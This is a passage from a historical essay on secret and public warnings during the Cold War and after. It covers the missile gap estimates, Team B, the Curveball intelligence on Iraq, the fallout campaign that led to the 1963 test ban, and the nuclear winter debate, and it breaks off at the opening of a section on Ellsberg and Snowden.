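A month after the Gaither Report, the agencies issued a joint forecast, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the first ten Soviet ICBMs to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ten. These figures were estimates of what Soviet industry could probably achieve, and nobody had seen the missiles. The CIA (1958) conceded that the evidence was insufficient, but explained that a programme on course for 500 missiles would not yet have involved enough activity to detect. That was reasonable in 1958, but it meant that a lack of evidence could not count against the forecast.

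Senator John F. Kennedy was talking about a "missile gap" by August 1958, and the figures in the press grew larger. According to Military Wiki, the columnist Joseph Alsop referred to classified intelligence in a 1959 syndicated article and wrote that the Soviets could have as many as 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones.

By then the CIA had begun to doubt that the Soviet Union was running a crash missile programme. A panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but counted only 15 by August. The agencies dropped the idea but still forecast hundreds of missiles. Their February 1960 estimate appears below beside the number of launchers that analysts later concluded the Soviet Union had. The figures come from a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

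| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main error concerned the SS-6 missile. It flew well but was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. American analysts saw the tests continue and assumed deployment would follow. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

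Money probably influenced the estimates too. In the next round of forecasts, the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, expected 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The CIA expected 150, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, expected 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). But even the lowest forecast was more than ten times too high, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation.

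The Air Force also kept evidence from the other agencies. It had briefed their chiefs on a long list of suspected launch sites without giving the supporting data to the committee responsible for missile intelligence. The committee's chairman, himself an Air Force colonel, had to demand it. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the known test range, and rated four others as possible and none as probable. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but found no sign of such an effort. The Air Force replied that American intelligence must be missing it.

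Congress gave little encouragement to those who doubted the missile gap. At a closed hearing in January 1960, senators led by Lyndon Johnson questioned Allen Dulles for hours about why the forecasts had come down. They suspected that the administration had changed its method to make the gap disappear, and Dulles kept explaining that the CIA had better evidence.

### Four missiles, or ten to twenty-five

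Satellite photographs settled the missile gap dispute. In August 1960 the first successful flight of Corona, a secret American reconnaissance satellite, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That June the intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers, but by 21 September they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

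Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In a passage quoted in *Are you really in a race?*, he recalls a lower estimate, that the Soviet Union had "exactly four" ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, while the United States had about forty. The essay dates this estimate to June 1961, which cannot be right if the June figure was 50 to 100.

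The September text, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), largely explains the difference. The agencies gave a range because they had good coverage of only a little over half of the areas where Soviet missiles were most likely to be. The low end allowed for the possibility that the Soviet Union could fire from only "a few launchers", at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk, and the high end allowed for sites the satellites had missed. Ellsberg's figure of four matches the number analysts settled on later, after studying the whole Soviet programme. He may have seen the evidence for the low end at the time, or he may have combined his memory of 1961 with the later count.

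Both figures refuted the claim of a missile gap. The agencies wrote that the Soviet force could devastate some American cities but posed only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and still claimed about 50 Soviet launchers.

### What the United States built

Eisenhower carried out little of what the Gaither report proposed. The Joint Committee on Defense Production found that the report had no immediate effect beyond a slight rise in defence spending. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, went further as president. In early 1961 he sped up production of Minuteman, a new land-based missile, and of the submarines that carried the Polaris missile. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs on land and 656 missiles at sea.

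Kennedy's administration knew by the autumn of 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States, but it kept building missiles. Factories and bases were already operating, and many members of Congress wanted more missiles. General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, pressed for about 10,000 Minutemen, according to Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network. White House advisers later recalled that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought about 1,000 was the smallest number he could defend in Congress. Officials who wanted a large force could still cite the new intelligence, because the September estimate included a projection that the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963.

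It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the false warning. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that fear of a gap brought the missile build-up forward by about five years, roughly the time before the Soviet Union expanded its own force, but this is a guess. The Atlas ICBM had held top priority since 1955, and Sputnik would have frightened Americans even without the Gaither Report. The belief in a gap probably made the American build-up larger and earlier but did not cause it.

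The build-up also affected the Soviet Union. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. This exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a Communist Party congress, and the essay argues that the humiliation may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Soviet leaders then built missiles in earnest. During the 1960s the CIA began to make the opposite mistake. Its *Soviet Strategic Force Development* describes a general tendency to underestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

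### Team B

Critics of the CIA seized on those underestimates. In 1975 the president's outside advisory board on intelligence proposed that independent experts examine the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts and write a rival estimate. The CIA director refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The panel on Soviet strategic aims, one of three outside panels, became known as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members and advisers were mostly sceptics of arms control, including Paul Nitze, who had helped draft the Gaither Report.

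Pipes's group reported in December 1976. It argued that CIA analysts counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Team B believed that these leaders did not accept that both sides would lose a nuclear war, and were building forces to fight and win one.

Team B's specific forecasts proved inaccurate. It thought the Soviet Union might have produced 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235 that year and took until the 1990s to build roughly 500. Soviet leaders had promised in 1979 to build no more than 30 a year, but they were already building at close to that rate. Team B also found no evidence of a Soviet system that could track American submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. In 1983, CIA analysts concluded that Soviet spending on new weapons had barely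 grown since 1976, when Team B warned of an intense build-up.

Pipes had a better case on Soviet doctrine. Warsaw Pact records opened after the Cold War include plans for the early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in a European war. Those plans do not show whether Soviet leaders believed they could win a nuclear war against the United States.

Reporters learned the outline of Team B's conclusions within weeks. Nitze and Pipes also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobby group founded in November 1976 that campaigned for higher military spending and against SALT II, a treaty to limit nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan joined the committee and, as president, gave dozens of its members government posts. Team B therefore clearly influenced the debate and gave the treaty's opponents the authority of people who had seen the secret files. Its effect on decisions is less certain. President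 Jimmy Carter shelved SALT II in January 1980 because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, and military spending had started to rise before Reagan took office.

A Senate committee that reviewed the Team B exercise in 1978 criticised the selection of members from only one side of the argument. Congress already had reason to be cautious about such warnings. When the Joint Committee on Defense Production printed the Gaither Report in April 1976, it included a foreword noting that Americans had received "annual notice" for years that the Soviet Union was about to overtake them.

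### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that he had helped Iraq build laboratories on trucks to produce biological weapons. This was false, although he had worked at the site he described. The Germans sent about a hundred reports of his interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which used the codename Curveball for him, but they would not let American officers question him.

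President George W. Bush later appointed a commission under former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman to find out what went wrong. In an extract on the website 911plus, the commission finds that the defence agency did not even try to validate Curveball's reports, and calls this a major failure. Analysts saw early signs of trouble but attributed them more to an unstable personality than to lying.

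Curveball's story changed the American agencies' view of Iraq's biological weapons. In the late 1990s they had judged that Iraq could have such weapons. In their October 2002 estimate, they concluded that it did, and that its programme was bigger than before the Gulf War of 1991. In another passage on 911plus, the commission calls the mobile laboratories "instrumental" in this change and says the agencies relied mainly on Curveball for information about them.

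Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He cited an eyewitness, showed drawings of the trucks and said Iraq had at least seven of these mobile factories. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that both major official inquiries traced this part of the speech to CIA information that came mainly from Curveball. The agencies had a few other sources, but intelligence officials had already labelled one of them a fabricator, and nobody removed his account.

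Some people inside the government had reason to doubt Curveball. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, said a German officer warned him in late 2002 that Curveball might be inventing things, and said he passed the warning on. The CIA's director, George Tenet, and his deputy said they did not remember such a warning. A military doctor, the only US official to have met Curveball before the war, read a draft of Powell's speech the day before Powell gave it and wrote to the CIA with his doubts. A CIA official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

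UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time, and The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’* points out that they were not finding the facilities American intelligence had pinpointed. Three days after the speech, a team visited the site Curveball had described and found a wall where he said trucks drove in and out. The invasion began on 20 March.

The Robb–Silberman commission reported in March 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraqi weapons (quoted by the Arms Control Association). It found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgements. The Carnegie Endowment noted that, near this finding, the commission also described how the CIA had removed two analysts for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability. One of them had checked his story in Iraq in 2003, after the invasion, so the episode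 cannot explain the decision to go to war. It does show that analysts could be removed for raising doubts even when they had strong evidence.

The commission itself repeated a doubtful claim that American contractors had replicated the laboratory design and found that "it works", according to FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, investigated and concluded that nobody had built a mock-up with the equipment in the drawings. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports Leitenberg's finding that the drawings Powell used were apparently all that anyone had ever made.

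Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied, and said he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. He probably did not cause the war, since Congress had authorised force in October 2002 and the Bush administration had other arguments for invading. But he supplied the most vivid part of the public case, and without him the agencies would have had little basis for saying that Iraq definitely had biological weapons.

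### How secrecy protects a false warning

Secrecy made these warnings harder to correct than a mistake in a published calculation, which outside scientists can check. The people best placed to correct them often could not see the evidence. CIA analysts lacked the Air Force's list of sites, and American officers could not interview Curveball. Correcting a warning in public was even harder, because an official could leak an alarming conclusion in one sentence, but refuting it meant revealing how the government knew it was wrong. Eisenhower doubted the missile gap but would not disclose the U-2 flights that helped justify his doubts.

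The warnings also suited people who already had a policy in mind. The Air Force wanted missiles, Team B's members distrusted arms control, and the Bush administration was preparing for war. None of this proves bad faith, and a convenient warning can still be true, but people are less likely to demand that it be checked. The senators who fiercely questioned Allen Dulles about a falling estimate might have asked more about the evidence when the estimates were high.

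Secret evidence does not always support the more alarming estimate. Photographs from the Corona satellites were as secret as anything in the Gaither Report, and they ended the belief in a missile gap because every agency eventually had to account for the same images. Team B saw the CIA's files and still overestimated the threat, so access to secret evidence does not ensure an accurate estimate if everyone who receives it already agrees.

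### The case for preparing for the worst

Officials had a serious argument for acting on these warnings. If *p* is the chance that a danger is real, *L* the loss that preparation would prevent, and *C* the cost of preparing, then preparing makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. The Gaither panel's most urgent measures cost $19 billion. With a one in ten chance that they were needed, they were worth buying if they would prevent more than $190 billion in losses, and a nuclear war would have cost far more.

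American intelligence had also underestimated threats. US officials had expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build its first atomic bomb, but it took four years. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger than Western agencies had realised. An analyst in 2002 who remembered these mistakes had good reason not to conclude from a lack of evidence that there was no threat.

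The argument justifies some precautions better than others. The Gaither panel wanted bombers ready to take off within minutes. This was justified even without a missile gap, because Strategic Air Command was vulnerable to a surprise attack by Soviet bombers. The panel's call for better intelligence was sounder still, since good intelligence could show whether the rest of the programme was necessary. The case for building 600 missiles depended much more on the forecast being right, and the panel did not count the risk that the Soviet Union might respond by building more of its own. *C* has to include the rival's reaction, which may be the largest part of it for a large weapons programme.

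The invasion of Iraq is even harder to defend on these grounds. The worst case justified sending inspectors, and they were already there. With a few more months, they could have tested Curveball's story with little downside, and the United States could still have invaded if they had found the trucks he described.

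## Fallout and nuclear winter: two public campaigns by scientists

Radioactive fallout came down on every country, and anyone with a suitable counter could measure it, so governments could not hide it as they could hide evidence about missiles. From 1954 scientists used such measurements to campaign against nuclear testing, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Twenty years later, other scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet. That warning also became famous, but both the science behind it and its effect on policy are disputed.

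### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected it to yield 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it yielded 15. The usual explanation is that they had treated lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, as nearly inert. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the official account of the error was still classified.

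The explosion pulverised the coral and scattered it as radioactive ash. The ash fell on more than 230 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was 14 miles outside the danger area the US Navy had marked. The crew received about 290 roentgens of radiation, more than 70 times the limit for American atomic workers. Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died that September of liver disease that the radiation may have made worse.

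Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that the boat had been inside the danger area, and American specialists would not tell Japanese doctors what the ash contained. But Japan had no atomic secrecy law, so its scientists could analyse the ash and publish their results. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos ten years earlier, used their data to work out that most of the bomb's energy came from splitting ordinary uranium in a final stage, which explained why the bomb produced so much fallout.

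India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea on 30 April 1954. They argued that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union could use a halt to catch up and then break the agreement.

### How strontium-90 reaches bone

Strontium-90 worried scientists more than any other substance in fallout. It forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split, and half of it remains after about 29 years. A large hydrogen bomb throws it into the stratosphere, where it spreads around the world before coming down over months or years, mostly in rain. Cows eat the contaminated grass and pass some of the strontium into their milk. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so the body builds it into bones and teeth, where it irradiates the surrounding tissue, including the bone marrow. Young children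 were most exposed because they drank a lot of milk and their skeletons were growing.

It was harder to say how many people this would harm. Edward Teller stressed that the risk to any one person was tiny, while the chemist Linus Pauling multiplied small risks by the world's population and predicted many thousands of deaths and birth defects. Both could be right. If fallout gave each of 3 billion people an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of fatal cancer, nobody would notice the added risk, but 30,000 people would die. The underlying dispute was whether very small doses cause any cancer at all. Population studies could not settle it, because so few extra cases could not be detected among the ordinary ones. By later estimates, the average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources.

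### A manifesto, private conferences and a petition

The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement after Bravo and sent it to Einstein, who signed it days before he died in April 1955. Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July, with eleven signatories, including Pauling and Rotblat. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and cited the Japanese fishermen as evidence of how far the fallout could travel. The manifesto asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, but did not ask for a test ban. Its signatories thought that an agreement to give up nuclear weapons might reduce tension but would not survive the outbreak of war.

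The manifesto also called for scientists to meet. In July 1957, scientists from ten countries, 22 in all, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, with funding from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. The Soviet Union and China were among the countries represented. The Pugwash conferences that followed were private, and many participants had influence with their governments. They resembled Haas's epistemic communities, although members from rival countries shared technical knowledge more than political aims. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested monitoring underground tests with sealed, automatic seismic stations. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. The 1963 treaty did not include it, but it is a clear example of a proposal passing from scientists to a head of government.

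In 1957 Pauling began collecting scientists' signatures for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition with 9,235 names. Later signatures brought the total to about 11,000. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd ordered him to name the people who had helped collect the signatures. Pauling refused, fearing reprisals against them, and the subcommittee backed down. He had already given up the chairmanship of his division at the California Institute of Technology, where trustees disliked his politics. He received the 1962 Nobel Peace Prize, which the Norwegian committee announced in October 1963, on the day the test ban came into force.

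### The St Louis Baby Tooth Survey

The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents, started collecting baby teeth at the end of 1958. Baby teeth form before birth and in early infancy and exchange little calcium with the body afterward, so they record the strontium a child absorbed while the teeth were forming. The survey's booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, called them "an irreplaceable source of scientific information".

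The physician Louise Reiss directed the work. Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries, drugstores and scout groups. They catalogued almost 15,000 teeth in the first year, according to the Becker Medical Library at Washington University. Parents recorded when and where their child was born and what milk the child had drunk. A single tooth held too little strontium to measure, so laboratory staff grouped teeth by type and year of birth and then crushed them. The Missouri Encyclopedia describes a counter shielded by two 250-pound steel plates from the hull of an old battleship. Steel made before 1945 was useful because it contained no fallout.

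In November 1961 Reiss published the first results in *Science*. Among children born in the early 1950s, those born later had more strontium-90 in their teeth. The paper established that teeth were a practical way to monitor a whole population. It did not show that any child had become ill, and the survey never followed the children's health, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

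The survey helped bring fallout to public attention and into the Senate's debate on the test ban treaty, but its influence on Kennedy's decision to sign the treaty is unproven. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the survey with having "ultimately persuaded" him, but the dates make this doubtful. The most striking figure, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. Children start to lose their teeth at about six, so nobody could have known this before the end of the decade. Louise Reiss's husband, Eric, also a physician, presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the treaty, but by then the negotiators had finished it. Kennedy also had other evidence of contamination, including the government's own measurements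 of strontium in milk.

### From moratorium to treaty

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in March 1958, just after finishing a large series. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of control posts could detect most tests. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year while the governments negotiated. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, favoured the offer largely because he thought testing was weakening support for the United States abroad. His reasoning is good evidence that public alarm affected the decision, although Pauling's petition was only a small part of that alarm. By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing.

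The moratorium lasted almost three years but produced no treaty. The main difficulty was that underground explosions could look like earthquakes on a seismograph. American officials wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders regarded inspection as spying. In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested banning only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but Khrushchev refused. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and in October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

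Kennedy and Khrushchev came closer to agreeing on a test ban after the Cuban missile crisis that October. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, but Kennedy's negotiators wanted at least seven, partly because they doubted that the Senate would accept fewer. In July 1963 the two governments and Britain dropped underground tests from the talks and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. Its supporters included Dodd, who had demanded Pauling's list of names in 1960 and co-sponsored a resolution for an atmospheric ban in May 1963.

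Underground testing continued. Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs a vigorous underground programme to win their support for the treaty, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

### What the campaign against fallout changed

The missile crisis explains the date of the treaty better than the campaign does. Fear of fallout was strong in 1958 and 1959, but the three governments reached agreement only after they had come close to war. Kennedy also worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, and said in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. An atmospheric ban would make it somewhat harder for new countries to develop them. When he presented the treaty on television in July, he gave fallout as one of four reasons to support it,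 along with lower tension, fewer nuclear states and a slower arms race. He gave that speech after the decision, so it is better evidence of what he expected voters to care about than of his motives.

The campaign does help explain what the treaty covered. A ban that allowed underground tests could do little to slow the arms race, but it removed nearly all the fallout. Verification also favored a partial ban, because the parties could monitor the atmosphere without inspectors. Still, they could have given up on a treaty when the inspection talks failed, but public fear of fallout made a partial ban worth having. Support for a complete ban weakened once testing moved underground, which suggests that much of the political pressure had come from fear of fallout. The United States kept testing until 1992, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force.

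The health benefit was real, whatever the motives. Mangano, Gaus and colleagues (2023), in *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths*, report that strontium-90 in the St Louis teeth rose throughout the testing years and then declined sharply. The campaign therefore probably contributed to a lasting constraint, the highest of the four levels of effect, though the constraint was narrower than the one Pauling had asked for.

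### How burning cities could cool the planet

In 1981 the Swedish journal *Ambio* asked the chemist Paul Crutzen to write about how a nuclear war would affect the ozone layer. He and John Birks realised that smoke from the fires might matter more. In their 1982 article, they calculated that the smoke could block much of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere, but they did not estimate the change in temperature.

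The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes the mechanism. The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking buildings apart. Where there is enough to burn and the wind is light, separate fires can merge into a firestorm with a powerful column of rising air. The smoke contains black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so the smoke can rise further. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years and spread around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, the land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and rainfall declines, so crops could fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

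Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, made the first estimates of the cooling. Their paper appeared in *Science* in December 1983 and introduced the term "nuclear winter" to the scientific literature. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war put about 225 million tonnes of smoke into the air. Temperatures in the interior of northern continents fell by about 35 °C, to about −23 °C, and stayed below freezing for months.

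Government scientists had already reached a similar result. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a reprint of a National Security Archive text, describes an internal study from August 1983 at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two main American weapons laboratories. The study found that a war of 5,300 megatons could cool continental land by up to 30 °C. Livermore's scientists had no incentive to exaggerate the dangers of nuclear weapons, which gives the result some added credibility. But they also started from Crutzen and Birks, and a draft of the TTAPS study was circulating at the time, so their work was not fully independent confirmation. Teller, Livermore's former director, looked for ways to weaken the theory but conceded in *Nature* that nuclear winter "has not been excluded".

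### Thompson and Schneider's lower estimates

The one-dimensional TTAPS model calculated how conditions changed with height but had no geography, so it could not show warm ocean air moving over land. It also spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start. TTAPS acknowledged that the oceans would reduce the cooling. A National Research Council report and later international work gave estimates of 10 to 20 °C of cooling.

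Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research used a three-dimensional model with oceans, seasons and rain. In *Foreign Affairs* in 1986, they reported that a war in July would cool northern land by about 10 to 15 °C for a few weeks, and that a winter war would have much less effect. They thought human extinction was now extremely unlikely. Newspapers called the result "nuclear autumn", which made it sound milder than it was, because Thompson and Schneider still expected severe damage to farming. A short cold spell in July can destroy a rice or wheat crop, and countries that depend on imported food would suffer most.

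The way Sagan publicized the findings had made the revision more damaging. He announced them in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, almost two months before they appeared in *Science*, and argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that might trigger a climatic disaster. A critic in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* called the theory an example of "the political misuse of science". Sagan argued that action on a danger this large should not wait for certainty, and the early studies did justify concern. But he had tied his proposal for deep disarmament to specific estimates, so opponents could attack it whenever those estimates fell. He lost more credibility in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming in South Asia. He was wrong, because the smoke stayed low and washed out quickly, though scattered oil fires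 are a poor test of what firestorms would do.

### The Reagan administration's response

Congress ordered the Defense Department to assess what nuclear winter meant for American policy. Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger (1985), replied in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* that the issue would "only strengthen the basic imperative" of American policy, the prevention of nuclear war. He found support in the theory for every major weapons programme the administration already had. He argued that new missiles would start fewer fires because they were more accurate and less powerful than old ones, and that a freeze on nuclear weapons, which a large protest movement was demanding, would stop this improvement. He also argued that the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight, might reduce the smoke more than any arms cuts the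 Soviet Union was likely to accept.

Weinberger was right that the uncertainties were very large, but one of his examples was weaker than it looked. He cited a new study that found 30 to 300 times less smoke from fires outside cities than TTAPS had assumed. Wildfires produced only about a third of the smoke in the main TTAPS scenario, so removing all the wildfire smoke would still have left around 150 million tonnes, most of it from cities. Weinberger answered that the United States did not target population, but many military and industrial targets are in or near cities.

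Reagan took the idea fairly seriously, and the National Security Archive records that he called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". A 1985 study for the Pentagon, which was not official policy, questioned whether civil defence plans and the choice of targets still made sense, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The clearest decision to follow from the warning was to pay for research. The Defense Department's spending on the subject was due to rise from $400,000 in 1983 to $2.5 million in 1986.

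Governments could reduce fallout by ending atmospheric tests, while keeping their arsenals and continuing to test underground. Avoiding nuclear winter by disarmament would have meant giving up most of their weapons, and nobody could say reliably how many were safe to keep. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) attribute the decline in government interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to the impracticality of such policies and the mixture of science and politics. Fallout had also been found in children's teeth, while the evidence for nuclear winter came only from computer models.

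### Did nuclear winter influence Gorbachev?

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, said in an interview in 2000 that models of nuclear winter by Russian and American scientists had been a "great stimulus" to act against nuclear weapons. He may have learned of the findings from one of his advisers, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who led a committee of Soviet scientists that had studied and publicised nuclear winter. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, which is consistent with his having believed the theory.

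But his statement came about fifteen years later, when he had reason to present his policies as a moral choice. He also had other motives for arms control, including a weak economy, the cost of matching American weapons and, from April 1986, the Chernobyl disaster. The agreement he signed with Reagan in 1987 eliminated one class of missiles and left tens of thousands of warheads, far more than any of Sagan's proposals would have allowed.

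American officials at the time had little evidence of what Soviet leaders believed about nuclear winter. The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, a declassified intelligence study from December 1984, stated that the leaders' private views "are not known". Three months later, Weinberger told Congress that the Soviet Union showed no sign of treating nuclear winter as more than an opportunity for propaganda. He argued this from the fact that Soviet scientists had mostly repeated American research, which is weak evidence of their leaders' beliefs. Warnings of nuclear winter may have strengthened Gorbachev's dislike of nuclear weapons, but showing that they changed a decision would require minutes or letters from 1985 to 1987.

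### The science since 2007

Research nearly stopped in the mid-1990s and revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed that each side exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. In the model, the fires sent 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, the world cooled by an average of about 1.25 °C, and rainfall dropped by a tenth. The cooling was much smaller than the 1980s estimates, but it lasted for years, and the figure is a global average that includes the oceans.

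Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos challenged the result in 2018. They simulated the fires themselves and found that less than 250,000 tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, too little to affect the climate significantly. When they instead put 5 million tonnes into the stratosphere, the simulated climate cooled by as much as 2 °C. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about the fires, and much less about what soot does once it is high enough. Robock and Toon objected that Reisner had modelled an American suburb, which has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city and is less likely to produce a firestorm. According to Scouras and colleagues, a later Livermore study found a larger effect than the Los Alamos group had, but a shorter one than Robock's group expected.

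Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence, and their committee reported in June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own, so it produced no temperature forecast. It proposed four scenarios for others to study, from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads, and noted that plausible wars are now much smaller than those in the early studies. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about what would burn, how much soot would result and how societies would respond. It recommended that modelling groups run the same scenarios and compare their results. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided.

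The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, with Britain, France and Russia voting against. The panel's report, due in 2027, will be the UN's first such study since the 1980s. The panel has 21 members, and its remit is wider than that of the National Academies' committee. It includes radioactive fallout, which Congress had left out of the committee's study.

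## Ellsberg and Snowden: secret documents given to the press

The scientists who studied nuclear winter had to guess which cities a war would burn, because governments keep their target lists secret. Daniel Ellsberg read the American nuclear war plans in 1961. He tried to change them from inside the government, and in 1971 he gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of documents about its surveillance of communications. Congress rewrote a surveillance law within two years, but the effect of Ellsberg's leak on the war is much harder to establish.

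### The casualty graph of 1961

Ellsberg worked at RAND and believed in the missile gap until 1961. In the spring of that year, while advising the Pentagon, he studied the plan for general nuclear war. It called for one enormous attack on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, even if China had taken no part in the fighting. Ellsberg suspected that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had never worked out how many people this would kill, so he drafted a question for the White House to send them in President Kennedy's name.

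By his account, the chiefs answered within days with a graph showing 275 million people dying at once in the Soviet Union and China, rising to 325 million within six months. Asked about the rest of the world, they raised the total to about 600 million, a fifth of humanity, including perhaps 100 million people in allied countries downwind of the explosions. They had not counted deaths from fire because they thought its effects too hard to predict.

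Ellsberg also drafted new guidance for the war plan, which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, sent to the chiefs that May. The next version of the plan allowed a president to spare China or hold back from attacking cities. McNamara and several of his other advisers wanted the same changes, so it's hard to say how much Ellsberg's draft mattered. Still, this confidential work probably affected nuclear policy more than anything he later published about it.

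### Seven thousand pages on Vietnam

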